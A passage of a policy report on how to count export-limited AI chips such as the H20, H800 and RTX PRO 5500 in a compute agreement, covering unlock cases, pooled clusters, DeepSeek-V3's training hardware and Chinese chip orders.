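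The A800 kept the A100's arithmetic speed. Nvidia's datasheet for a later A800 workstation card lists 432 Tensor Cores and a peak of 623.8 trillion operations per second with sparsity. The A100s that *Otus Supercomputer* describes also have 432 Tensor Cores, and their rate without sparsity is 311.9 trillion. That is exactly half the A800 card's figure, as expected for chips of equal speed, because sparsity doubles the peak rate.

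Nvidia told Reuters that the A800 "cannot be programmed to exceed" the US limit. If true, this rules out an ordinary change of settings, but Nvidia could have enforced the limit with fuses, the package or signed firmware. HotHardware guessed in *NVIDIA's A800 Data Center GPU Sidesteps US Ban on Chip Exports* that Nvidia used a lock like the one that slowed cryptocurrency mining on its gaming cards. Miners eventually got around that earlier lock.

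The H800 of 2023 did the same with the H100. Data Center Dynamics' *Nvidia creates pared back H100 GPU for export to China called H800* reported that Nvidia had cut the link speed by about half and declined to disclose the exact differences. *Dissecting the NVIDIA Hopper Architecture through Microbenchmarking and Multiple Level Analysis* (2025) lists 114 SMs and 456 Tensor Cores for the PCIe version of the H800, the same numbers Nvidia gives for the H100 PCIe.

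So the A800 and H800 would pose little problem for an agreement that counted only arithmetic, because an as-sold count would give each about the same value as the matching unrestricted product. Their slower links would matter only if the agreement counted link speed.

#### What Nvidia cut in the H20

In October 2023 the US government changed its export rules to restrict chips based on their arithmetic rate, regardless of link speed. Nvidia responded with the H20, which has the H100's full link speed but a much lower arithmetic rate. *From Nominal Capacity to Deliverable Compute* (2026) compared vendors' and third parties' figures for the H20's arithmetic rate and found that they agreed on the usual value of about 148 trillion operations per second.

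Nvidia has never disclosed how many SMs are active on the H20. The figure of 78 comes from a public Geekbench 6 benchmark result, which Mujtaba reported in *NVIDIA's China-Compliant H20 GPU Has 41% Fewer Cores & 28% Lower Performance*. If it is right, 66 of the 144 SMs are inactive, which is too many for faults to explain. In the model above, the average die has less than one flaw, and even with ten times as many flaws per square centimetre it would have about eight. Some H20s may contain dies that were too faulty to become H100s, but most of their inactive SMs were very probably sound when the factory made them.

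This assumes that the H20 uses the ordinary GH100 die. Zhang concluded that it does, mainly because Nvidia had no time to design another. The timing supports this. The new US rules came out on 17 October, and on 9 November *Nvidia's New China AI Chips Circumvent US Restrictions* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2023) reported that Nvidia already had product samples. Zhang also gives the H20's die area as 814 square millimetres, the same as the H100's. He also infers that Nvidia physically disconnected circuits on dies meant for H800s. Such a change would be irreversible, and outsiders could normally detect it only by reverse engineering. Nvidia hasn't confirmed any of this, and Zhang was unsure whether the method made sense for such a large area.

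The inactive SMs explain only part of the H20's low arithmetic rate. At the H100's clock speed, 78 SMs should deliver 585 trillion operations per second, about four times the official figure. A slow clock probably doesn't explain the gap. The H20's ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, which doesn't use the Tensor Cores, runs at 44 trillion operations per second according to Mujtaba, and the H100's at 67 trillion. The H20 therefore reaches 66% of the H100's rate with 59% of its SMs, so the active SMs seem to run at full speed or slightly above it, though one of the figures may be a little off. Nvidia must therefore have limited the Tensor Cores inside SMs that otherwise work normally. It also limited 64-bit arithmetic, which fell from 34 trillion operations per second on the H100 to 1 trillion on the H20.

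Nvidia hasn't disclosed how it limited the H20's Tensor Cores, which may be the most important unknown about the chip for a counting rule. If fuses disable parts of them, removing the limit would be about as hard as reactivating the inactive SMs. If firmware slows them down, someone who removed the cap might get up to 585 trillion operations per second, or 0.59 H100-equivalents, without reactivating any SMs. The H20's 400-watt power limit might keep it somewhat below that.

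Some indirect evidence suggests that Nvidia has no cheap way to reverse the limits. When the US government stopped H20 exports in April 2025, Nvidia was left with a large stock. Sternlicht (2025), in *Nvidia's chips are among the world's hottest commodities*, reports that the company wrote off $4.5 billion and that its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the inventory could not be "sold or repurposed". Nvidia saved about $1 billion by reusing some materials. It would have had a strong reason to turn finished H20s into H100s if it could have done so cheaply. But the company gave no technical explanation, and the experts Sternlicht interviewed mentioned other reasons for not converting the chips, such as the cost of retesting and the risk of undercutting newer products. A government that badly needed computing power might accept costs that Nvidia would not.

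The H20 uses more of the GH100 design's memory stacks and shared cache than the 80-gigabyte H100 does. It has six memory stacks instead of five and 60 megabytes of shared cache instead of 50. Its stacks run at the same speed as the H100's, giving it a bandwidth of 4.0 terabytes per second. The products on this die therefore can't be put in a single order from weakest to strongest, which makes it harder to say what their maximum capability is.

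### Three candidates for the attributed maximum

- The full die as designed is the rate a chip would reach if every SM on the die worked.
- The best product is the highest rate of anything the maker sells with that die design.
- The highest performance measured is the best result that anyone has recorded in a test of the type.

Under the full-die standard, every GH100 product, including the H100 itself, counts as 1,079 trillion operations per second, which is a TPP of about 17,270 or 1.09 H100-equivalents. This standard is stable because the number of SMs in a design doesn't change when Nvidia launches another product. A laboratory can also check the number by opening a chip. The standard comes closest to START I's 40 percent rule, which was based on what a missile could lift. However, the figure of 1,079 is calculated at the H100's clock speed, and a chip with 144 active SMs might have to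 run more slowly to stay within its power limit. Memory is a bigger difficulty, because the die alone doesn't determine a maximum bandwidth. Nvidia designed it for six stacks of either of two kinds of memory, and the H200 later used a third, faster kind.

The best-product standard gives the H20 the rate of the H100 and H200, or 1.00 H100-equivalents. This rate produces the count of a million H100-equivalents for a million H20s. Anyone can look it up, and it describes a chip that people can buy. However, it can change without any change in the chips being counted. Suppose an agreement had counted memory bandwidth in early 2024, when the H20 was on sale and the H200 was not. The H20's bandwidth of 4.0 terabytes per second was then about as high as that of any product using this die. Once the H200 went on sale, the attributed bandwidth of every H20 would have risen by 20%.

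A maker could also keep the value low by never listing its best chips. This is a minor worry with Nvidia, which earns more by advertising them. It is more serious with a company that supplies its own government and could deliver its best dies without publishing a datasheet.

Using the highest performance measured is closest to SALT II's flight tests, but the result depends on which chips count as one type. If every GH100 product belongs to one type, a test of an H100 sets the value for the H20. If the H20 is a separate type, its arithmetic performance can't be counted as more than 148 trillion operations per second until somebody unlocks one. The parties to SALT II had to negotiate a similar question about the Tupolev-142 and the bomber it resembled.

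The result also depends on the task and the conditions. Pedersen and colleagues ran large matrix multiplications continuously on an H100 and found that its clock averaged 1.35 billion cycles per second, because the chip slows itself to control power and heat. At that speed the H100 cannot exceed 731 trillion operations per second, so an H20 that reached its full 148 would measure 0.20 H100s instead of 0.15. Mujtaba reports that the H20 scored 71% as much as an H100 with 132 SMs on a Geekbench test of general computing. Patel and colleagues described the H20 as over 20% faster than the H100 at running language models, but they wrote before mass production began, so they probably calculated this from the specifications rather than testing it.

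| Basis for counting | One H20 in H100-equivalents | A million H20s |
|---|---|---|
| As sold | 0.15 | 150,000 |
| Measured, sustained matrix multiplication (upper estimate) | 0.20 | 200,000 |
| Measured, Geekbench 6 | 0.71 | 710,000 |
| Best product | 1.00 | 1,000,000 |
| Full die | 1.09 | 1,090,000 |
| Running language models (early estimate) | over 1.2 | over 1,200,000 |

For the H20, choosing between the full die and the best product changes the count by only 9%. The two measured values differ by a factor of about 3.5, so the count depends heavily on which test the parties choose. An agreement could specify the task, the number format, the power limit and the length of the test, but negotiators would know which choices favoured their own chips. Verification would be harder than it was for missiles because a chip test happens indoors, where the other side cannot observe it. A government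 could buy foreign chips and test them itself, but it could not do this with chips that a rival makes and keeps at home.

For arithmetic, the best product looks like the most practical of the three, with the full die as a fallback for makers that don't publish reliable datasheets.

### The RTX 5090 and the RTX PRO 5500

Two cards from Nvidia's later Blackwell generation are a useful test because they have the same arithmetic hardware but different memory. Both use the GB202 die, with 170 of its 192 SMs active and 680 Tensor Cores, according to TechRadar's *The RTX PRO 5500 runs the exact same GB202 configuration*. The RTX 5090 is a gaming card that launched at $1,999. The RTX PRO 5500, which appeared in September 2026, is a workstation card that one US reseller lists at $17,999 and that Chinese companies have ordered in very large numbers.

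| | RTX 5090 | RTX PRO 5500 |
|---|---|---|
| Active SMs, out of 192 | 170 | 170 |
| Memory (GB) | 32 | 84 |
| Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | 1,792 | 1,398 |
| Power (watts) | 575 | 600 |

All three standards are easy to apply if the cards run at the same clock speed. The full-die standard would count both cards as having 192 SMs, 13% more than they have. The best-product standard would count them as having 188 SMs, like the RTX PRO 6000, which is 11% more than they have. A test should give roughly equal results for the two cards, since Tom's Hardware's *Gaming takes a backseat as Nvidia overhauls the RTX 5090* describes their performance as comparable. The overcount is much larger for the weakest card on the die, the RTX PRO 5000. It has 110 active SMs, and the best-product standard would count 71% more.

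Once memory is considered, it is no longer clear which of the two cards is better. A model with 20 billion weights of 8 bits each takes up 20 gigabytes and fits on either card. The 5090 runs it faster, reading the weights in 11 milliseconds per token, while the PRO 5500 takes 14. The 70-gigabyte model from the earlier example fits on a single PRO 5500, which reads it in 50 milliseconds, but would need three 5090s.

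Taking the highest value for each measure separately would avoid a choice between the two cards, but it would describe a card that Nvidia does not sell. Both cards would count as having 170 SMs, 84 gigabytes of memory and a bandwidth of 1,792 gigabytes per second. The PRO 5500 has the larger memory but a narrower and slower connection to it, so this method would credit it with the other card's memory speed.

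A country with 100,000 of each card would have 11.6 million gigabytes of memory in total, but counting the cards at separate maxima would give 16.8 million, or 45% more. Total bandwidth would be 12% too high, while total arithmetic would be correct. All of the extra memory comes from the 5090s, each of which would be counted as having 52 gigabytes more than it does.

The result changes if the type covers every product on the GB202 die. The highest values are then 188 SMs, 96 gigabytes and, by the usual figures, the same 1,792 gigabytes per second, and one real card, the RTX PRO 6000, has all of them. The same is true of Hopper, because the H200 matches or beats the other Hopper products in the table on arithmetic, bandwidth and links. But this depends on which products happen to be in the range. An agreement that mixes standards could also attribute a combination that no Hopper chip has,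 such as the full GH100 die's 1,079 trillion operations per second with the H200's 4.8 terabytes per second.

One remedy is to choose a single real product for each die and attribute all of that product's values to every chip with the die. The parties could pick the product with the highest arithmetic throughput and use bandwidth to break ties, which would give the H200 for Hopper and the RTX PRO 6000 for GB202. This would avoid combinations of values that no real product has, but it would still count a 5090 as having 96 gigabytes of memory when it has 32.

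It may be better to treat arithmetic and memory differently. Inactive SMs and capped Tensor Cores are already on the die, which is some reason to count them, but memory that Nvidia never installed is not in the unit. An agreement could attribute the maximum arithmetic capability to each chip and count only the memory installed, so the country in the example would be counted as having its actual 11.6 million gigabytes. The owner might still add memory to a 5090 later, but would first have to obtain the memory chips and suitable boards, and another government could try to monitor those purchases.

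## Cases in which limited chips were unlocked

Capability that a maker has switched off or capped matters to a count mainly if the owner can restore it, and owners sometimes can. In October 2026, independent developers removed a limit on AI arithmetic from three generations of Nvidia gaming cards, the RTX 20, 30 and 40 series. A few weeks later, another developer reversed fused limits on a card with the same die design as the A100.

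### The half-speed limit on gaming cards

When a Tensor Core multiplies 16-bit numbers, it can add up the products in 16 bits or in 32. The 32-bit total is more accurate, and most training depends on it. On the affected gaming cards, Nvidia ran the 32-bit version at half the speed of the 16-bit one. Nvidia's specifications list both rates, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia RTX 20, 30, and 40-series GPUs hacked*, and its professional cards from the same generations as the RTX 20 and 30 (Turing and Ampere) never had the limit. One of these, the RTX A6000, uses the same chip design as gaming cards of its generation but does this arithmetic at full speed, according to TechSpot's *Modders unlock hidden AI power on Nvidia RTX 20-, 30-, and 40-series*. So the gaming cards had the circuits for the full rate, and Nvidia limited their speed, probably to make businesses buy the more expensive professional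 cards.

A developer who goes by Zagitta published the first unlock, for the RTX 30 series, and others adapted it for the other two generations. TechSpot collected their measurements.

| Card | What the tests measured | Before (trillion per second) | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 4090 | Peak instruction rate, 16-bit | 165.6 | 331.6 | 100% |
| RTX 4090 | Real matrix work | | | 12–34% |
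| RTX 3090 Ti | Matrix multiplication in bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in training | 87.5 | 157.4 | 80% |
| RTX 3090 Ti | Matrix multiplication in the standard 16-bit format | | | 35% |
| RTX 2080 Ti | Matrix multiplication, 16-bit | | | 36–64% |

The 4090's peak doubled, but its real matrix work sped up by a third at most. Olšan, in *Odemykání GPU je zpět. Mod obnovuje uměle omezený výkon karet GeForce*, suggests that cards run into other limits, such as memory bandwidth or power. The gain also depends on the task. Reading a user's prompt, which involves a lot of arithmetic because the model processes all the tokens together, became 14% to 36% faster. If the arithmetic ran twice as fast, it must have taken between a quarter and a half of the prompt-reading time before the change.

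Chatbots produced answers at about the same speed after the unlock, because memory bandwidth limits that step. A 4090, which reads roughly 1,000 gigabytes per second, needs about 20 milliseconds per token to read a model with 20 billion weights of 8 bits each. The unlock only cuts the arithmetic time for that token from 0.24 milliseconds to 0.12.

Most of these figures come from the developers and cover a handful of cards, although an independent owner tested the 4090 on real matrix work. Nobody has published a success rate, but the cap worked the same way on every card of a model, so there is little reason to expect large differences between units. Zagitta considers hardware damage very unlikely, while the developer of the RTX 2080 Ti version warns that running the Tensor Cores at full speed could cause it. When Olšan wrote, there seemed to be no equivalent unlock for the newer RTX 50 series.

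### Why the cards' TPP stays the same

The unlock doubles the 4090's peak rate in one kind of arithmetic but leaves its total processing performance (TPP) unchanged, because TPP uses the highest rate the chip can reach. With 16-bit totals, the card could already do about 331 trillion operations per second, which gives a TPP of about 331 × 16 = 5,300, or 0.33 H100-equivalents. The unlock only brings the slower arithmetic up to the same rate. Olšan likewise notes that the unlock doesn't raise the card's advertised figures but lets it reach them in operations where it had fallen short.

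If the formula used the rate with 32-bit totals, the 4090 would have risen from 0.17 to 0.33 H100-equivalents in October. Because the formula doesn't use that rate, an as-sold count based on TPP already included the capped capability before then, mostly by chance.

TPP is based on the maker's claimed performance, so it also doesn't reflect any changes an owner makes afterwards. This did no harm for the 4090, but TPP would miss most of the changes made to Nvidia's CMP 170HX.

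### A mining card with the A100's die

Nvidia launched the CMP 170HX in 2021 for mining the cryptocurrency Ether. It contains the GA100, the die Nvidia designed for the A100. Ernicke's *Nvidia-Mining-GPU* reports that the die has 128 SMs, of which 108 are active on an A100 and 70 on the mining card. One version of the card has five memory stacks totaling 80 gigabytes, but buyers could use only 8.

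Owners recovered the missing capability in two stages. In the summer of 2026, the developer Amogh Munikote released software that made 64 gigabytes usable on this version and restored some of the arithmetic capability. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia crypto mining GPUs hacked to restore locked-away VRAM* put the price of such a card at $250. On 8 August, MPAK (2026) reported in *Старенькие майнинговые карты Nvidia CMP 170HX взлетели в цене на порядок* that prices had risen about tenfold.

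Another version of the card, which Nvidia sold with 10 gigabytes of memory, had less usable memory once unlocked, despite its higher official capacity. *NVIDIA CMP 170HX* (Popular AI, 2026), a newsletter article on the unlocks, reports that owners could use 40 gigabytes. An experimental setting made the card report 80 gigabytes, but programs froze or produced errors when they used more than about 40. The capacity that a modified card reports is therefore poor evidence of how much memory it can use.

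The second stage came on 10 November, when a developer called Kate published a physical modification that reversed fused limits. Of the ten 8-gigabyte cards she examined, nine had all 80 gigabytes working and the tenth had 64. Kate tested the memory by reading and writing heavily and by running AI models on the cards, which is much better evidence than a reported capacity.

Ten cards are still a small sample. Even if they were chosen at random, the share of all such cards with 80 gigabytes of functioning memory could plausibly be anywhere from about 55% to nearly 100%. The sample may not be random, since it consists of the cards one developer happened to get.

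The modification also re-enabled SMs. Ernicke's figure of 80% more cores implies about 126 active SMs, compared with 108 on an A100. Popular AI describes a hobbyist who reached exactly 126, along with 80 gigabytes of memory, after nearly 15 hours of work. The modified card beat the A100 in Kate's test of general 16-bit arithmetic, which does not use the Tensor Cores.

| Card | Active SMs | General 16-bit arithmetic (trillion per second) | Per SM |
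|---|---|---|---|
| CMP 170HX, software unlock | 70 | 50.1 | 0.72 |
| A100 | 108 | 72.5 | 0.67 |
| CMP 170HX, physical modification | about 126 | 85.9 | 0.68 |

The modified card's rate per SM is nearly the same as the A100's, so the recovered SMs seem to work and run at normal speed. This is one benchmark, though, and Popular AI cautions that Tensor Cores and language models need separate tests. If the Tensor Cores scaled similarly, the card would reach about 364 trillion operations per second, compared with 312 trillion for an A100. It would then exceed the best product built on the same die, so a count that used the A100 as the attributed maximum would be too low.

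Unlocking did not automatically restore the links to other chips. According to Popular AI, getting the faster links to work can require further changes to the board and the software. For a large cluster, faster links could matter more than a few extra SMs.

The physical modification also takes far more effort than the software. Ernicke reports that it requires one to 48 hours of repeated attempts per card, that the changes are permanent, and that a mistake can leave the card unusable. Later in November, other owners reported both successes and failures.

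### Faster memory on the V100

Late in November, the developer Eric Hartford released an unofficial driver for Nvidia cards, written with help from AI tools. WinFuture's *Nachgebauter Nvidia-Treiber umgeht GPU-Sperren, steigert Performance* (2026) describes the results on a server with eight V100s, an older data-centre chip. The driver runs the chips' memory at the speed of the V100S, a faster variant. Measured bandwidth rose from 822 to 1,041 gigabytes per second (27%), and 16-bit Tensor Core arithmetic became 9% faster.

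The V100s produced text from a language model 3.5% more slowly than with Nvidia's own driver, although the extra bandwidth should have helped most with this task. The new driver must therefore have slowed the chips more than the faster memory sped them up. Whether this counts as unlocking is also debatable, because Nvidia may have capped good memory to distinguish the two products, or it may never have checked that the V100's memory was reliable at the higher speed. Hartford's project is also meant to lift limits on many other cards, from ten-year-old models to the current Rubin generation, but by early December the developers had tested it only on V100s.

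### The mining limiter that Nvidia removed by mistake

In one of the earlier cases, Nvidia itself accidentally disabled the limit. In February 2021 it announced that its new RTX 3060 gaming card would mine cryptocurrency slowly, so that more of the cards would go to gamers. HotHardware's *NVIDIA Confirms GeForce RTX 3060 ETH Mining Limiter Was Accidentally Deactivated* explains that the limiter halved the mining rate and relied on the hardware, the start-up firmware and the driver together. Nvidia had promoted it as "unhackable", according to TechSpot's *Nvidia removes driver that bypassed the RTX 3060's Ethereum mining limiter*.

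The RTX 3060's limiter lasted about a month. By 16 March 2021, when bit-tech published *GeForce RTX 3060 hash rate unleashed by development driver*, Nvidia had released a test driver for developers without the complete limiter. AnandTech's *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle* reported that owners who installed it could mine at the card's full rate. TechSpot found that this worked on most RTX 3060s, while Nvidia acknowledged it only for "some configurations". Nvidia withdrew the driver within a day or so, but copies were already circulating.

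The three layers of protection did not help, because Nvidia had code to switch the limiter off for its own work, and that code became public. Olšan notes that Nvidia blocked later workarounds for mining limits with driver updates. These updates are a partial remedy at best, since an owner can keep the old driver.

### Disabled cores, paid upgrades and added memory

Buyers were recovering disabled parts of chips long before AI made it profitable. Around 2009, many owners of AMD's three-core Phenom II processors got a fourth core working. In other units that core was faulty, and using it caused crashes. Olšan lists three later AMD graphics cards, the Radeon R9 290, R9 Fury and RX 460, on which owners restored disabled blocks. Some R9 290s contained the complete, working chip of the more expensive R9 290X. On the RX 460, owners could raise the number of active arithmetic units from 896 to 1,024,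 a gain of 14%.

Chipmakers sometimes sell the disabled capability themselves. In 2010 Intel offered a $50 upgrade for one of its Pentium processors, which switched on extra cache and a feature that lets each core run two tasks at once. In 2023 it began charging customers to activate, through software, special-purpose circuits built into some of its server processors. The maker designs these limits to be reversible on every unit and decides who may reverse them.

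Adding memory is different because the owner has to install parts that the card never had. Wccftech's *nvidia modded rtx 4090 with 48 gb vram finally gets tested out* describes an RTX 4090 with 48 gigabytes, twice the original amount, which its builders intended for AI work. TechSpot says that RTX 2080 Tis with 22 gigabytes, also double the original, are popular with people who build AI machines on a small budget. The developer of the RTX 2080 Ti unlock ran his tests on one of these, so two unrelated modifications had increased that card's memory and arithmetic performance since it left the factory.

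### Results by kind of limit

| Kind of limit | Case | What came back | Where it worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware or driver | RTX 20, 30 and 40 series, 2026 | Full rate with 32-bit totals | A few tested cards |
| Firmware or driver | RTX 3060, 2021 | Full mining rate | Most cards |
| Firmware or driver | V100, 2026 | 27% more bandwidth | Eight cards in one server |
| Firmware or driver, in part | CMP 170HX, summer 2026 | 64 GB instead of 8, or 40 instead of 10 | Depended on the version |
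| Fuses | CMP 170HX, November 2026 | 80 GB and up to 126 SMs | Nine of ten cards for the memory |
| Disabled parts, some of them faulty | Phenom II and older Radeons | Extra cores or arithmetic units | Units with sound circuits |
| Memory never installed | RTX 4090 and RTX 2080 Ti | Twice the memory | Cards that a workshop rebuilt |

The main difference between a firmware cap and a fused limit is how much work it takes to unlock each card after the first. Once one person had worked out how to remove a firmware cap, others could do the same with a download and almost no effort. Reversing the fused limits on the CMP 170HX took hours of physical work on every card and ruined some of them. For binned parts, success depends on whether the disabled circuits are sound.

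These limits often lasted for years. The RTX 2080 Ti went on sale in 2018, the CMP 170HX in 2021 and the RTX 4090 in 2022, and their unlocks all appeared in 2026. These cases don't seem to show that a cap will hold for most of a chip's useful life, because few people had a reason to attack the limits until they wanted cheap hardware for running AI models at home. The limits are also getting easier to bypass. Hartford used AI tools to help analyse Nvidia's driver, and the hobbyist who reached 126 SMs used them too.

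These cases are not enough to estimate the probability that someone will unlock a given chip, because people who try and fail rarely write about it, so the number of attempts is unknown. The missing failures make limits look weaker than they are. Some owners, such as smugglers or government laboratories, would also keep a success quiet, which makes limits look stronger than they are. Nearly everyone in these cases was a hobbyist with a cheap card who wanted attention. A company with thousands of expensive accelerators has more to gain from unlocking them, but also more to lose if they break, and no reason to publish the result.

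### The A800, H800 and H20

None of these cases involves an A800, H800 or H20. Unlocking an A800 or H800 could recover little computing power, because Nvidia mainly reduced the bandwidth of their links to other chips. Unlocking an H20 could recover much more, and the closest comparison is the CMP 170HX, a mining card. Nvidia left 55% of the SMs active on that card and, if the benchmark report is right, 54% on the H20.

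The comparison supports the view that most of the H20's inactive SMs are sound, since 56 of the 58 inactive SMs on the hobbyist's mining card were successfully re-enabled. It also shows that a limit fused into the silicon is not necessarily permanent. Before November 2026, a negotiator could reasonably have assumed that nobody outside Nvidia would reverse such a limit on a data-centre die.

Kate's exploit is much weaker evidence that anyone could unlock an H20. It relied on a weakness in the GA100, and the H20 has a newer die that may not share that weakness. Nvidia also limited the H20's Tensor Cores separately, by a method it hasn't disclosed, so an owner who reactivated every SM might still have a slow chip.

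If a method did exist, the hours of work per card would not prevent a large stockpile from being unlocked. At 48 hours per card, the slowest time Ernicke reports for the mining card, one workbench running nonstop could unlock about 180 cards a year. Unlocking a million H20s in a year would take about 5,500 workbenches. That is a large project, but a government could manage it if it badly wanted the computing power.

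## Combining many limited chips, and why that is a different problem

An owner who can't unlock weak chips can still pool them, which means buying more and linking them together. Pooling doesn't make any single chip stronger. An H20 in a cluster of thousands still performs 148 trillion operations per second, but the cluster can do work that one chip can't, such as running a model too large for one chip's memory. Pooling doesn't make an as-sold count less accurate, whereas unlocking makes it too low by raising a chip's capability.

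### What is lost when more chips share the work

By their specifications, 6.7 H20s can do as much arithmetic as one H100. They do less in practice because they have to exchange data, and together they also use more power and fail more often than the H100.

In one common training method, each chip has a copy of the model and processes part of the text. After every step, the chips average their corrections to the weights so that the copies stay identical. The amount of data a chip sends depends on the model's size and hardly at all on how much text the chip processed. A weak chip therefore needs almost as fast a connection as a strong one.

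Suppose a cluster trains a model with 7 billion weights on 16 million tokens per step. Training takes about six operations per weight per token, so either 1,000 H100s or 6,700 H20s running at 40% of their peak rate finish the arithmetic in 1.7 seconds. The corrections fill 14 gigabytes at 16 bits each, and each chip sends about twice that with the usual method. Sending this data takes 0.56 seconds over a network connection of 50 gigabytes per second, and the chips can do most of it while they calculate.

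The H20s can keep up only if each has its own connection of that speed, which means 6.7 times as many network cards, cables and switch ports. If they had to share the H100 cluster's network capacity, the exchange would take 3.8 seconds and each step would last more than twice as long.

An H100 SXM can draw up to 700 watts and an H20 up to 400. Matching one H100's arithmetic speed takes 6.7 H20s, which together can draw up to about 2,700 watts, nearly four times as much.

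Failures also increase with the number of chips. In its 2024 report on the Llama 3 models, Meta counted 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training on 16,384 H100s, or about one every three hours. With 6.7 times as many chips that fail equally often, an interruption would occur about every 28 minutes. After each interruption, the cluster must return to its last saved state, so operators would need to save more often and would still lose more work.

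How much a pool loses also depends on what the maker limited and what the owner wants to do.

| What the maker limited | Work that suffers most | Work that suffers least |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic, as on the H20 | Training, and reading long prompts | Producing text for a few users at a time |
| Memory bandwidth | Producing text | Training on large batches |
| Links, as on the H800 | Training or running a model split across many chips | Running a model that fits on one chip |

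Pooling chips adds the least overhead when a model fits on one chip. Each chip can then run its own copy and answer different users without exchanging data with the others. A thousand weak chips used this way serve a thousand times as many users as one.

### DeepSeek-V3 on 2,048 H800s

The best-known model trained on export variants is DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024. It was among the strongest open models of its time. DeepSeek trained it on 2,048 H800s, which have the same arithmetic rate as the H100 but an NVLink speed of 400 gigabytes per second instead of 900.

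DeepSeek's technical report and a 2025 follow-up paper describe how the team designed the model and its training around those links. DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, in which each token passes through only a few of many blocks of weights, called experts. It uses 37 billion of its 671 billion weights per token. This reduces computation, but the experts are on different chips, so the chips must constantly send tokens to one another. According to the technical report, this communication would have taken about as long as the computation.

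The team reduced the problem in several ways:

- Data moved at about 160 gigabytes per second inside a server and 50 between servers, so the team allowed each token to go to experts on at most four servers. A token crossed the slow network once per server and then used NVLink to reach the right chips.
- A schedule called DualPipe let the chips compute on one batch of tokens while they exchanged data for another.
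- The team reserved 20 of each chip's 132 SMs for handling communication. Those SMs, 15% of the total, did no arithmetic for the model during that time, although a cluster of H100s would probably have needed some of them for this too.
- They avoided splitting individual layers across chips during training, a common technique that needs very fast links.
- They did most of the multiplication at 8 bits and also sent some of the data at 8 bits, which halved its size.

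DeepSeek reported that the main training run took 2.664 million chip-hours, or 54 days on 2,048 chips. Later stages brought the total to 2.788 million, or about 318 years on a single H800. At an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour, the total would cost $5.576 million. DeepSeek said that this figure, which is often quoted as the cost of the model, excludes earlier research and experiments. It also doesn't reflect the price of buying the chips.

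### Huawei's CloudMatrix 384

Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, from 2025, is a single product that links 384 weaker chips, Ascend 910Cs, closely enough that software can treat them as one large machine. The research firm SemiAnalysis compared it in April 2025 with the GB200 NVL72, then Nvidia's leading system.

| | CloudMatrix 384 | GB200 NVL72 |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 384 | 72 |
| Dense 16-bit rate per chip (trillion per second) | 780 | 2,500 |
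| Total rate (trillion per second) | 300,000 | 180,000 |
| Total in H100-equivalents | 303 | 182 |
| Power (kilowatts) | 559 | 145 |

Huawei's system had 1.7 times the peak arithmetic rate of Nvidia's, but it needed more than five times as many chips and nearly four times as much power, which is 2.3 times as much energy per operation. Huawei also had to connect the chips with almost 7,000 optical transceivers, devices that send data through glass fibre, while Nvidia could use copper cables inside one rack. If a 910C delivers only 60% of an H100's performance, as DeepSeek's researchers reportedly found, Huawei's system is equivalent to about 230 H100s.

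A country with plenty of electricity can accept such high power use, so weak chips can still make a strong cluster. But the CloudMatrix does not support a type rule. The 910C is slower than Nvidia's best chips because of Huawei's design and the manufacturing available to it. Nobody cut it down from a much faster product, so it has little or no hidden capability for the rule to count.

### Orders for three million RTX PRO 5500s

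Demand for pools of weaker chips grew very large in 2026. On 20 October, Reuters' *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over US$35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* (2026) reported that the three Chinese technology companies had ordered more than three million RTX PRO 5500s, at about $11,400 each. Chinese customers ordered more than six million in total. The card is among the most powerful Nvidia products that Chinese companies can still buy. US rules bar the B300 from China, and exports of the H200 need case-by-case approval.

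Chinese companies had shown little interest in a similar card, the RTX 6000D, a year earlier. Stan (2026), in *Nvidia blames “outdated” curbs as China orders $35bn of RTX PRO 5500s*, attributes this to their hope that the US government would soon allow stronger chips. That hope faded while computing power remained scarce. The three companies want the new cards mainly for inference, which makes sense because pooling chips loses the least performance in inference.

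Most of these orders will probably go unfilled. One of Reuters' sources said that Nvidia had told partners to expect 5% to 10% of what they requested. Another said Nvidia could make at most three million of the cards for the whole world in 2027. In November, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia can only fulfill 1% of China’s massive $70 billion GPU order* cited a Bloomberg report that only "some tens of thousands, or roughly 1%" would arrive over the next few months. The 1% estimate is compatible with the 5% to 10% estimate because it covers a shorter period. All these figures come from unnamed sources. Buyers who expect rationing have a reason to order more than they need, so the orders may overstate real demand.

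Converting the orders to H100-equivalents requires the card's TPP. A reasonable guess is just under 4,800, the main per-chip threshold in US export law, because Nvidia can sell the card to China. That makes each card worth about 0.30 H100-equivalents. The guess could be too low, because the RTX 5090 has the same number of active SMs and a TPP of about 6,700, or 0.42 H100-equivalents. Either Nvidia capped the PRO 5500's arithmetic speed or the guess is wrong.

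| | Cards | H100-equivalents at 0.30 each |
|---|---|---|
| Ordered by the three companies | 3,000,000 | 900,000 |
| 10% of those orders | 300,000 | 90,000 |
| 5% of those orders | 150,000 | 45,000 |
| 1% of all Chinese orders, at $70 billion and $11,000 per card | about 64,000 | about 19,000 |

The three companies' orders would be worth 1.7 times Huawei's 2025 Ascend output, but the expected deliveries are worth a small fraction of that output. An agreement should therefore count delivered cards rather than orders.

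#### Weimob's cluster

Weimob, a Shanghai company that provides marketing and online-shop software, is a smaller buyer with a more definite plan. On 26 November it announced contracts to buy 5,000 of the cards for about 430.5 million yuan, or 86,100 yuan each, according to 快科技's *英伟达RTX PRO 5500成香饽饽！上海公司豪掷4.3亿元* (2026). Weimob split the purchase between two suppliers, 4,000 from one and 1,000 from the other, to reduce the risk of failed deliveries.

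The company wants to use the cards for its own AI products, which generate images, videos and marketing material, and later rent out spare capacity. The News International's *China's Weimob turns to Nvidia RTX PRO 5500 for AI GPU cluster* (2026) adds that any expansion will depend on chip supply and demand. The company has signed the purchase but does not yet have a working cluster.

If all the cards arrive, the cluster will be surprisingly similar to DeepSeek's in some respects.

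| | 5,000 RTX PRO 5500s | 2,048 H800s |
|---|---|---|
| H100-equivalents by arithmetic | about 1,500 | 2,048 |
| Total memory (GB) | 420,000 | 164,000 |
| Total memory bandwidth (TB/s) | 6,990 | 6,860 |
| Fastest link between chips, each way (GB/s) | about 64 | 200 |

Weimob's cluster has almost the same total bandwidth as the one that trained DeepSeek-V3, so it could roughly match that cluster at generating text with a model that fits on one card.

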